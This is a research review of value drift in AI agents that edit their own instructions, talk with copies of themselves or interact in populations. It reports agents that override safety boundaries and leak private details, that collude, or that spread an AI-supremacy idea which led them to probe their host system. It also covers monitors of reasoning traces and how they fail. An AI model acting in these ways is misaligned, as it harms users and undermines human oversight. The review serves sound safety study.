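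The researchers searched for failures, so these percentages do not measure how common the problem is. They began with 12 candidate safety tests per sequence and kept five that the unchanged agent had passed. They then had a model reword each test up to five times, looking for a version that the evolving agent would fail and the unchanged agent would pass. This procedure largely explains why the unchanged agents failed none of the 720 tests.

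A fairer comparison counts every wording the researchers tried. The evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32 percent, and the unchanged agents failed 833, or 24 percent. Both failed in 591 cases. The remaining eight-point gap probably overstates the effect of self-editing, because the researchers reworded the attempts to trip up only the evolving agent. On this evidence, self-editing worsened a problem the models already had.

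A general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the failures, because the evolving agents completed 47.2 percent of the tasks in the safety tests, compared with 35.7 percent for the unchanged agents. Greater ability may account for some of the failures, though, since an agent can't disclose anything in a message it never finishes.

Whether these failures count as value drift depends on the rule behind them. A controller rule that puts completeness ahead of privacy applies to every task, so it is closer to a value than a record the agent retrieves only for similar tasks. Some of the failures are invented facts, which may reflect poor judgment about evidence rather than a change in what the agent favours.

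### Catching and undoing bad edits

The monitor in the table reads the agent's *reasoning trace*, the text in which a model works through a task before answering. Kimi K2.5's evolving agents held on to an unsupported claim in 69.6 percent of traces, compared with 43.3 percent for the unchanged agents, and overrode a safety boundary almost twice as often.

The monitor follows each risky item, such as a private detail or an unsupported claim, through the trace and checks whether it is still part of the plan at the end. A simple classifier flags suspicious traces, and a language model then reads the flagged ones. Together they caught 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.

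The method worked poorly on skills because a program can be harmful even when the reasoning looks harmless. It also needs access to the full trace. Grok 4.3's traces were encrypted, and GPT-5.6 Luna provided only summaries. Most of the difference between evolving and unchanged agents disappeared in those summaries.

Developers can also inspect an edit before the agent adopts it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) proposes a critic that scores each new skill for risk when the agent writes it, and a second check when a later task calls for the skill. A repaired skill replaces the original only if it still works on harmless tasks. This reduces harm but makes the agent less useful, because some skills combine a good routine with one unsafe step. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* found a similar tradeoff. Its safeguards cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4 to 6.2 percent but raised the rate of missed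 improvements from zero to 16.5 percent.

Restoring the original instructions is simpler, but it may not be enough if the agent has stored memories in the meantime. Tallam (2026) tested this with GPT-4.1-mini in *Layered Mutability*. The original instructions called for careful answers that admit uncertainty, and a rewritten version called for quick, decisive ones. While the rewritten version was in use, the agent stored memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original instructions but kept the memories. A judge model scored the decisive style at 2.0 under the original instructions, 7.0 after the rewrite and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained.

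The test had only five tasks, and Tallam, not the agent, wrote the new instructions. It also had no comparison agent that kept the careful instructions throughout while serving the same impatient users, so the users' preferences alone might have produced the remaining shift. Still, a developer who reverses a bad edit should check what the agent stored while following it.

### Six models with a blank prompt

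SEABench pressured its agents through tasks and feedback. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, removed most of that pressure and let six models write their own system prompts from nothing. In each round, a model drafted a prompt, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, then adopted it, discarded it or declared itself finished. If it adopted the draft, it left a message for the next round, which started from the new prompt.

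In each run, the model was told to do whatever it liked, make itself happier, or make itself better. Each model did three runs per assignment, for a total of 54 across all models. Runs were normally limited to 20 rounds.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Average number of versions adopted | Drafts discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 68.2% |
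| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 3.6% |

Both Claude models stopped in every run, and GPT-4o stopped in 11 percent of its runs. The models stopped more often when they could do as they liked (15 of 18 runs) than when they were told to improve themselves (7 of 18).

Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version onwards. No model included deception, manipulation or power among the values in its prompts. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and the final version still had the same values, if accuracy and transparency count as honesty.

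The wording was less stable than the values. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model dropped words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that it had used in an earlier version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." When asked to make itself happier, Gemini called itself the Weaver, then the Gardener, then the Resonator. It criticised each persona as it moved on, but later returned to the old ones.

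The stability probably comes from the models' training. Stroganov asked five of the six models about their values without any self-editing, and each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers. The margins were small, but the result fits the mathematics of learners that return to their prior. The weights never changed, so the model editing the prompt had the same tendencies in every round.

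Stroganov stresses that the study measures the content of the prompts, not the models' behaviour. In the main check on behaviour, GPT-4o answered its own test questions under an old prompt and under the version that replaced it, and a judge running on the same model chose the better answer without knowing which was which. In all 20 comparisons, the judge's choice depended on the order in which it saw the answers. This makes the 101-version run look less reassuring, because if 100 edits barely changed what GPT-4o did, they were a weak test of whether its values could survive real self-modification. The Claude models provide little evidence on long runs because they usually stopped after adopting one to three versions.

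Even a mild instruction could change what a prompt was about. When models were told to improve, 99 percent of the prompts mentioned the user, compared with 31 percent when they were told to become happier. In one happiness run, GPT-4o had removed every reference to being an AI by the tenth version. Nobody tested whether these prompts made the models less helpful.

### Political views after tedious work

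An agent's working conditions can also affect what it writes for later agents. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Imas, Hall and Nguyen, 2026), published in the newsletter *Free Systems*, reports an experiment on this. The idea for the experiment came from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, where a few agents had posted about Marxism and others had upvoted their posts. In *AI seems to turn Marxist after overwork, top researchers find* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Nguyen said that agents that do a lot of work for no reward might plausibly lean towards Marxism.

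In each of 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro played "Worker C" in a team of four and summarised a technical document. The researchers varied four conditions independently.

- **Work:** the manager either accepted the summary quickly or rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong.
- **Pay:** the workers received equal credits, or unequal credits based on performance, on a coin flip or on a preference for a human-operated system.
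- **Management:** the manager was either respectful or curt.
- **Stakes:** the agent either heard nothing about consequences or learned that poor performers might be shut down and replaced.

Each agent then answered a political survey on a scale from 1 to 7. After tedious work, the models' answers showed slightly less faith in the existing system, and the largest change was in their agreement that society needs radical restructuring. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers also became noticeably more favourable to redistribution and trade unions. Pay and management style made no large difference.

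The shift was about 2 to 5 percent of the scale, or 0.1 to 0.3 of a point. For Sonnet, the researchers also report a standardised effect of 0.6, which counts as medium to large. This is the shift divided by the usual spread of answers, which implies a spread of at most about half a point. The effect looks large mainly because the model's answers vary so little between sessions.

A follow-up with 320 sessions tested whether the shift could outlast the conversation. The researchers asked each agent to write two or three paragraphs for a future instance of itself that would work in a different setting. New agents received these notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, those with notes from agents that had done the tedious work still expressed more critical views.

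The notes rarely mentioned politics, so a search for political words would have missed most of them. They described the work, and one that Gemini wrote for its successor included the instruction to "remember the feeling of having no voice". Imas and colleagues call this follow-up preliminary. It covered only one handover, so it shows that the shift can persist but not that it grows over repeated handovers.

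Role-play is a plausible alternative explanation, and the researchers raise it themselves. Language models learn from human writing, in which people whose good work keeps getting rejected often complain about the system. A survey about unions and inequality can prompt a model to produce similar complaints. Some agents also showed signs of detecting that they were in a study.

A model playing an aggrieved worker should also react to losing pay on a coin flip or facing replacement, but only the repeated rejections had a clear effect, which fits this explanation poorly. The rejections may have mattered more because they took up far more of the conversation. They also made the tedious sessions longer, and long stretches of harmless text can change an agent's behaviour on their own.

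Two further conditions would help separate these explanations. In one, an agent would do an equally long job, but the manager would accept its work at every stage. In the other, the agent would only read the log of another worker's tedious session before taking the survey. If reading the log produced the same answers, the agent's own experience would not be needed to explain them.

Role-play could still matter if the agent stayed in character while deciding an insurance claim or sorting job applications. The survey provides little evidence that agents do this, because a model's answers to a questionnaire are poor predictors of its choices. The researchers plan to test whether such agents shirk or sabotage their work.

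### Task pressure and free editing

In SEABench, agents that could edit their files to complete more tasks sometimes behaved less safely afterwards. In the tedious-work experiment, repeated rejection shifted stated views slightly. Stroganov's models had no outside task, and their stated values mostly stayed the same. These results suggest that drift is more likely to come from feedback that rewards only part of what people want than from the freedom to edit.

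The contrast is weaker than it looks, because SEABench measured conduct and Stroganov measured wording, and an agent's conduct may not match its wording. In one SEABench case, a Grok agent had written itself a template for delegating Alice's work that included a section on safeguards. It later listed those safeguards in full while drafting a plan for a colleague to close a contract beyond her authority. A count of value words in that agent's files would have shown no loss.

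None of the three experiments measured behavior after every edit, so they can't show whether one bad edit makes the next more likely. A better test would start with identical agents and let each make the same number of edits. One would edit freely, another would get feedback only on whether it completed its tasks, and a third would get feedback on safety as well. After each edit, all three would take the same safety tests, with wording fixed in advance. The third agent matters most for developers, since SEABench doesn't show how many of its failures would have occurred if the agents had seen their safety scores.

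## Copies of one model in conversation

Two copies of a model in open conversation have no tasks or feedback to respond to, whereas agents that edit their own instructions usually do. A researcher connects two instances, gives both an opening such as "You have complete freedom", and passes each reply to the other as if a user had written it. The weights never change, so effects can build up only in the context, which holds the whole conversation so far.

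### Claude Opus 4 and "spiritual bliss"

Anthropic reported the best-known result in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the company's tests of the model. In 90 to 100 percent of conversations between two instances of the model, they soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked and praised each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank space in place of sentences. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 of the 30-turn conversations that Anthropic analysed, 96 times on average.

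Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged without training intended to produce it. In automated safety audits, where Claude received specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, about 13 percent of interactions also reached this state within 50 turns. In one audit meant to draw out dangerous behaviour, Claude began by planning darknet nodes and ways to disguise cryptocurrency payments, and ended up writing short Zen verses about a gateless gate.

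When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they stopped before the spiritual stage. Anthropic also showed Claude transcripts of the longer conversations, and Claude said that they served things it valued and should continue. The early endings give little support to that answer, since a model that favoured the spiritual stage would presumably have kept talking.

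### How the end states changed

In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared several generations of Claude, using 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The table shows the most common topic and an end state Anthropic reported, and includes the share of conversations if the card's text states it.

| Model | Most common topic | End state |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | – |
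| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji back and forth (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange was a performance (46%) | Single emoji back and forth (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to stop (55%) |

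In this test, spiritual bliss no longer appeared from the 4.5 generation onwards, but the conversations still stalled. Some pairs invented a small task at the start, dropped it within a few turns, and then either tried to leave or repeated themselves. Two instances of Mythos Preview wrote a sonnet together and then kept saying goodbye, each promising the other the last word and then replying again.

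It is disputed whether later models lost the tendency or only stopped showing it in this test. *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?* (Korpman, 2026) compares paired conversations with monologues, in which a single instance keeps writing alone. Claude Opus 4.5 showed spiritual behaviour in 5 percent of the conversations and 98 percent of the monologues. The monologue figure fell to 12.5 percent for Opus 4.7 and 3.5 percent for Opus 4.8, but other prompts, including a menu of topics, could still bring the behaviour back. Korpman writes that Anthropic repeated the paired test on models up to Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model has no separate section on the test.

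Studies also disagree about Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran five 60-message conversations with each of seven models. Sonnet 4.5 settled into spiritual bliss within the first half of its conversations, as did Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The researchers used a different opening prompt from Anthropic's and a broader definition of bliss, which included a final stage of "symbolic compression". They may therefore have counted some exchanges as bliss that Anthropic would classify as emoji exchanges.

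### How a slight leaning adds up

The usual explanation is that each reply slightly exaggerates a leaning that both instances share. Suppose a conversation opens with a little spiritual language, say 5 on a scale of 100, and each reply is 5 percent more spiritual than the message before it. The score reaches 22 after 30 replies and 93 after 60, although no single reply differs much from the one before it. If one speaker made each reply 10 percent less spiritual than the message before it, the score would fall over time, because each pair of replies would multiply it by $1.05 \times 0.9$, which is less than one. A person might well do this by changing the subject or asking for an example, but a copy of the model has the same leaning and would tend to exaggerate it further.

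The biologist Richard Dawkins (2026) published a small example of this in *When Claudia met Claudius*. He carried letters between two instances of Claude that had each talked with him separately and had at first given balanced answers to a question about Donald Trump. One suggested that their caution had been cowardice. The other agreed at once, calling the balanced answers "cowardice wearing humility's clothing", and neither instance argued for balance.

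A conversation could reach the same end point without exaggeration. Each reply might close part of the gap to a level of spirituality that the model is biased towards, much as chains of learners converge to their prior. The steps would then shrink instead of growing, so distinguishing the two explanations requires scoring every turn for spirituality.

"Telephone game" experiments, in which a text passes down a chain of model instances, offer a way to measure this kind of pull. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues had each instance rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it, then gave only the result to the next instance. After 50 steps they compared the final text with the first on toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property they fitted a straight line,

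$$y_{\text{final}} = a + b\,y_{\text{start}}.$$

The attractor's *position*, $a/(1-b)$, is the value that the chain would leave unchanged. Its *strength*, $1-b$, is the fraction of the difference between starting texts that the chain removes. If texts that start at 20 end at 56 and texts that start at 80 end at 62, then $b$ is 0.1, the position is 60 and the strength is 0.9.

Weak attraction compounds quickly on this measure. If every step moves a text 5 percent of the remaining distance towards the attractor, the strength after 50 steps is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 0.92. Perez and colleagues found stronger attraction with open-ended instructions than with tightly constrained ones, and for toxicity than for length. A conversation with no task is about as open-ended as possible, which may be why end states are so easy to see there.

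The straight line can meet the "unchanged" condition at only one point, so it can't describe a chain with two end states or a cycle. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes a cycle found in 2025 by Zhilin Wang and colleagues, in which repeated paraphrasing settled into alternation between two versions of a text. The paper also cites Tacheny (2026), who found that the wording of the prompt strongly affects whether such a chain settles down or keeps exploring.

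Ko and Geiping's own experiment suggests that a model's opinions change differently from its tone during a conversation. They had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Conversations between copies of a model ended in a region characteristic of that model, whether or not the copies were assigned opposite sides. The models also filled in a questionnaire about the topic after each turn. With no assigned side, their answers settled at a level typical of the model, with Grok 4.1 more supportive and Claude Haiku below the midpoint, rather than becoming steadily more extreme. This looks more like a pull towards a preferred level than like exaggeration, and opinions are the part of the conversation closest to values.

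Pairing a model with one from another company doesn't reliably counter its drift either, because the partner has its own leanings, which may not oppose the first model's. When Ko and Geiping paired different models, the two ended on average 24 percent closer together than they had in their separate self-conversations. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual end point, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way towards its partner's. Models paired with Haiku also began to comment more on the conversation itself, which fits Anthropic's finding about Haiku's favourite topic.

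### Where the leaning comes from

The blogger Scott Alexander put forward the small-bias account in *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025). He likened the conversations to image generators repeatedly copying a picture until a slight bias becomes a caricature. This explains why a bias would grow but not its direction, since a bias toward gloom would grow in the same way.

Alexander suggested that the cause was Claude's character. Anthropic trains the model to be kind, curious and open-minded, and a character like that might lean slightly towards talk of consciousness and gratitude. The main alternative explanation is imitation. Human writing contains many stories in which machines wake up and wonder what they are, so a model talking to another AI with nothing to do may continue the conversation as those stories usually do. Ko and Geiping describe a related argument by the blogger Nostalgebraist,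 that developers never fully specified the assistant character and that models fill the gaps with patterns from their training text.

The changes between generations support the character account. The web presumably held more text about AI consciousness in 2026 than in 2025, including discussion of the bliss state itself. If the models were only imitating such text, later ones should have shown more bliss, but Anthropic found less. The company may have trained against the behaviour, but that would also mean later training had overridden what the models absorbed from human text.

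Three of the four models that reached bliss in Lopez-Sola and colleagues' experiment did not come from Anthropic, which is evidence against character training as the cause. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) reports that a single instance told to attend to its own processing will also claim to have experiences, and that models from different companies describe the state in similar terms. A common source such as human writing would explain the similarity. But most companies train their assistants to be warm, and newer models may have learned from older ones' output, so the similarity doesn't rule out character training.

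Opus 4.5 produced nearly 20 times as much spiritual language in monologues as in conversations. This counts against the version of the small-bias account in which mutual encouragement is essential, because that version predicts less spiritual language in monologues. A model writing alone still reads its own earlier text, so a leaning can build up without a partner. The difference suggests that the second instance in a conversation somehow limited the first one's spiritual language.

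Several experiments could separate the explanations:

- **Character:** train two copies of the same pretrained model, one to be warm and the other to be blunt. If character supplies the direction, only the warm copies should end in bliss.
- **Imitation:** tell both instances that they are human strangers on a train. If stories about AI supply the theme, most of the talk about consciousness should disappear.
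- **Exaggeration:** have a program rewrite each message so that it is no more intense than the one before. If the conversation still reaches bliss, it didn't need the exaggeration.

### Effects on later choices

A conversation between copies of a model can change topic and tone without changing the model's values, just as two people can talk about infinity until three in the morning and behave as usual at work the next day. The test for value drift is whether the conversation affects how a model handles something unrelated.

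Lopez-Sola and colleagues left each finished conversation in the model's context, then gave the model questionnaires about its view of the world and 300 harmful requests from fields such as chemistry and medicine. Afterwards, the models described the world as better, safer and more alive, and agreed more often with moral relativism. These shifts were larger than those from the opening prompt alone.

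The models also responded safely to more of the harmful requests. The increase was large for Gemini, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, modest for Grok and marginal for GPT-4.1 nano, while the Claude models were nearly always safe to begin with. Long, harmless text had the opposite effect on the agents that handled passwords. Gemini and DeepSeek declined no more harmless requests than before, so their increase did not come from refusing everything. Grok declined about six times as many harmless requests as before.

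Bliss itself may have contributed little to the safety gains. Conversations that ended in bliss led to larger gains, but they mostly involved different models from the other conversations. With DeepSeek, a conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less likely to succeed. Loss of ability could also account for some of the change, since a model that has spent 60 messages drifting into symbols might answer a request for a dangerous recipe with a vague poem. Such an answer is safe, but it is weak evidence of what the model favours. Counting refusals of harmless requests would not reveal this loss of ability, because a vague poem isn't a refusal.

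Claude's safety audits also raise the question of whether a change in conduct reflects a change in values. A model that abandons a criminal plan to write Zen verse is behaving better, but it would presumably abandon a legitimate task, such as a tax return, in the same way. That looks more like losing track of the task than coming to favour honesty.

Even if the change in conduct is real, it ends with the conversation unless the text is saved to memory or used as training data, so it isn't yet value drift.

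Training on the transcripts wouldn't necessarily strengthen the tendency, since the "bliss" trait that Roe and colleagues planted seldom grew under plain imitation. But a company could train on them without planning to, because people have published many of these conversations online. A developer could measure their effect by training one copy of a model on bliss transcripts and another on equally long conversations about arithmetic, then giving both the same practical dilemmas with an empty context.

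## Populations of agents exchanging messages

Unlike two copies in open conversation, agents in a larger group can often see what the others did and how well it worked. If some unusual conduct works, other agents copy it. Some conduct works better the more agents take part. It dies out if too few do, but past a tipping point each new participant gives the rest another reason to join. The group then has a *norm*, meaning conduct that each member keeps up because it expects the same of the others. The loop runs through the context, since each agent reads the record of what everyone did.

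### Collusion among eight agents

Han and colleagues, whose agents learned to skip a costly tool, also built a game with a tipping point. Eight agents simultaneously decide whether to collude. In one version, collusion succeeds if at least four join, and each colluder's capital grows by 20 percent. If fewer join, each colluder loses 20 percent of its capital. An agent that stays out keeps what it has. After each round, all eight see everyone's choice and the result.

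Let $q$ be the probability that enough of the others collude for one more colluder to succeed. Colluding then multiplies an agent's capital on average by

$$1.2q + 0.8(1-q),$$

which is more than 1 whenever $q$ is above one half. The table shows how likely each of the other seven agents must be to collude before joining them pays, if they decide independently. The last column shows what happened over three rounds with agents running on Qwen3-8B.

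| Colluders needed | Joining pays if each other agent colludes with probability above | Collusion over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | Rose |
| 4 | 36% | Rose |
| 6 | 64% | Fell, often to near zero |
| 8 | 91% | Fell, often to near zero |

The same model went in opposite directions depending on the threshold. This is better evidence of a tipping point than the decline in tool use, which looked like ordinary quick learning.

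Training against collusion lowered the starting rate without removing the feedback. With a threshold of four, 76.8 percent of untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1 percent after direct preference optimization (DPO) and 35.7 percent after reinforcement learning (RL). The RL rate is almost exactly at the break-even point, so a little early success could push the group toward collusion. In one game with RL-trained agents, five of the eight colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Some agents that had started cautiously later cited the five first-round colluders in their reasoning. The three starting rates match 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 decisions, which suggests that each comes from one eight-agent game in each of the seven settings the researchers wrote.

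The agents' values may not have changed, as with the skipped tool, because a successful first round may alter only an agent's estimate of what the others will do. In the game above, "colluding" meant sharing information, which the paper elsewhere calls cooperation, so the agents may not have been doing anything wrong. Moving the agents to a new group with no shared history would show whether they had kept anything from the old one.

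A second experiment had eight agents bargain over a number for six rounds. Some had to push the number up and the rest had to push it down, and an agent broke its role if its proposal didn't move in its assigned direction. Agents broke their roles more often in lopsided groups, such as one against seven. Violations became more common from round to round with GPT-4.1-mini and the original Qwen3-4B, but stayed low throughout with a version of Qwen3-4B trained by DPO to follow its role. The effects of training can therefore last in a group, even when most of the other agents are pushing in the opposite direction.

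### Agreement among copies

Errors that copies share weaken a majority vote much as they weaken an average of scores. Suppose that five judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k} \approx 0.84.$$

Five copies of a model with identical errors are right 70 percent of the time, exactly as often as one of them.

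Unanimity among copies is even more misleading. When five independent judges who are each right 70 percent of the time all agree, they are right 98.6 percent of the time. Copies with identical errors always agree, so anyone who treats them as independent will be almost certain of answers that are wrong 30 percent of the time.

Real copies fall between the two cases. If five copies share a single judgment on four questions out of five and judge independently on the rest, their majority is right about 73 percent of the time. Adding more copies could not raise this above 76 percent. An outside agent with different errors would help more than any number of extra copies.

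### A bias that single tests miss

Copies of a model can share a bias that nobody notices when testing them one at a time. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five games and isn't told that it belongs to a group. Even so, with three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds.

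Some letters won far more often than others, although the winner should have been a matter of chance. The researchers traced the reason in a version with only two letters, Q and M. With no memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. By its third game, it chose M 56.3 percent of the time.

The difference came from how the model responded to failure. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8 percent of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45.1 percent of the time. Without a bias, the two rates should have been equal. M therefore produced slightly more matches, and since agents almost always kept a letter that had just worked, this advantage grew until every agent used M.

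Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias among agents that show no bias individually, but it is more exact to say that every copy had the bias from the start and showed it only once it had a history to react to. Safety tests often begin with an empty context, so they could miss this kind of bias. Testers can find it in a single model by giving the model pairs of mirror-image histories and comparing its choices.

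### Assigned values over many conversations

The naming game is weak evidence about values because the letters are arbitrary and an agent gives up nothing by switching. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* measured values more directly, though only in roles played by models. The study gave 1,238 simulated people value profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and had them argue about topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. Each took part in about six conversations. After each one, the model stored a summary, including any change in the person's stance, for use in later conversations.

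Another model rated each person's values on two scales, one from traditional to secular and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values. The table's second and third columns use the stricter of the study's two scoring rules.

| Model | Showed the assigned values at the start | Drifted later | Traditional and survival-minded: assigned → final |
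|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% | 10.3% → 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% | 10.3% → 37.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% | 10.3% → 39.2% |

The last column compares the final values with the assigned ones, so the apparent convergence on one set of values may not have developed gradually. Most of the simulated people never expressed their assigned values, and few drifted later, so much of the distortion must have been there from the first two conversations. The models seem to have pulled the characters towards the models' own leanings straight away, and further conversation added little.

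The instructions affected this initial failure. Characters with a persuasive style were much less likely to express their assigned values. In a smaller test with 82 people, removing details such as age, job and religion raised GPT-4o's share of faithful characters to 71 percent, while drift stayed low.

The drift figures may be somewhat too low because the later measurement covers the whole history, including the first two conversations used as the baseline. Each person had about six conversations, so a change near the end would count for only a small part of the total. Comparing the first two conversations with the last two would be a stricter test.

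### Extremists and spreading ideas

A few agents that never change their choice can have a large effect on a group. After a group in the naming game had settled on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the other one. The share of such agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2 percent with Llama 3 to 67 percent with Llama 2, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with.

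Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, tried this with political attitudes by placing five extremists among 104 agents during a simulated congressional election. The extremists had instructions to keep their views unchanged, claim that the election was rigged, and campaign for an outsider. The ordinary agents read what reached them through a network, kept a diary of their beliefs, and rated six attitudes on a seven-point scale. The table shows how many points the ordinary agents moved towards the extremists.

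| Model | After round 1 | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.79 | 2.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.78 | 2.83 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.82 | 2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.46 | 0.74 |

Three models moved and stayed there. The Claude agents moved almost as far at first but then largely reverted, mostly in the second round. In a one-round experiment, all four models would have seemed about equally easy to sway. Chen and colleagues rule out refusals as the reason for the difference but don't explain the reversion. The Claude agents may have reverted because they gave more weight to their original characters once they had reread their own diaries.

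The evidence that the extremists caused the movement is weaker. The study measured movement from a survey taken before any interaction, and it had no control run in which the same agents talked without extremists. In a simulated financial crisis, the ordinary agents moved 2.79 points with one extremist present and 2.76 with ten. If extremists were the cause, we might expect ten to have a larger effect than one. The crisis itself, or discussing it and writing a diary, could account for much of the shift.

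The researchers did include a run without extremists when the agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. With GPT-5.5, cooperation fell from 95.4 to 83.0 percent when some agents always cheated. If there were five of those agents, as in the election, their own choices would have lowered cooperation only to about 91 percent. Much of the remaining drop was probably retaliation, since ordinary agents noted that they would stop cooperating with the particular agent that had cheated them, which is sensible and requires no change in values. But even if every game involving those five agents had ended in mutual cheating, cooperation would still have been about 86 percent, so some distrust may have spread to other games.

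An idea can also spread because it includes an instruction to pass it on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) seeded such ideas in teams of six coding agents. In each team, one agent had the idea in its instructions and could only message the others. The researchers counted another agent as converted only if it advocated the idea in its own memory file. In one team, a message about whale culture led the agents to start a "cetacean acoustic preservation project".

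Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. An ideology of AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one example, agents that adopted it stopped their coding task and began probing the computer system they were running on. Ideas also spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass them to the rest.

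The researchers produced these ideas deliberately, using another model to rewrite the seed instructions over many generations and keeping the versions that spread best. The result shows that self-spreading ideas are possible, but not how often they would appear without such selection. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it nearly immune to the ideas, which suggests that they influenced agents only weakly.

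### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, allowed a large population of agents to be observed outside the laboratory. It opened in late January 2026, and by 29 March it had about 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes them every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post.

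Wang and colleagues claim that isolated agents must lose safety, and they present Moltbook as a closed society where this is happening. In their examples, one agent invented a lobster-themed religion, Crustafarianism, and others wrote doctrine for it and announced that they had joined. A post titled "Wake the Machine" called for AI to break free of human control, and the replies praised it. In a thread on destroying human civilisation, some agents added details to the plan as a supposedly hypothetical exercise.

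The researchers selected these cases and don't report how many similar posts met with objections or silence. They also treat the site as closed, although people owned the agents, wrote their instructions and could post through them. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, and journalists found that a security hole let anyone post as any agent. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that only about 12 percent of the registered agents had posted or commented in its data.

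Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how much people had intervened. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person prompting it will interrupt the pattern. Li measured regularity by

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the intervals}}{\text{average interval}}$$

and classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this test and 54.8 percent were human-influenced.

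The test probably misses many autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours but posts only half the times it wakes. Its CoV is then $\sqrt{1-0.5}$, or 0.71, so the test would find it too irregular to be autonomous, although no person was involved. A long interruption, such as the 44 hours when the site was offline, raises the CoV further. Li used that shutdown to check the method, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether agents under human influence or agents on automatic schedules came back first.

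*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) estimates that only 15 to 20 percent of active posters had some human steering. The estimate relied partly on disclosures in agents' profiles, so it would miss people who didn't disclose their role. The true share is unknown because the site never checked who was writing.

The origins of the famous cases are somewhat clearer. The first post about Crustafarianism, which included the line "63 Prophet seats remain", came from an account that posted at irregular intervals, which suggests that a person wrote or prompted it. The first anti-human post came from an account that the timing test couldn't classify. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 percent of all posts after the shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Li takes this as a sign that people had been behind those posts, although a passing fad could also explain the drop.

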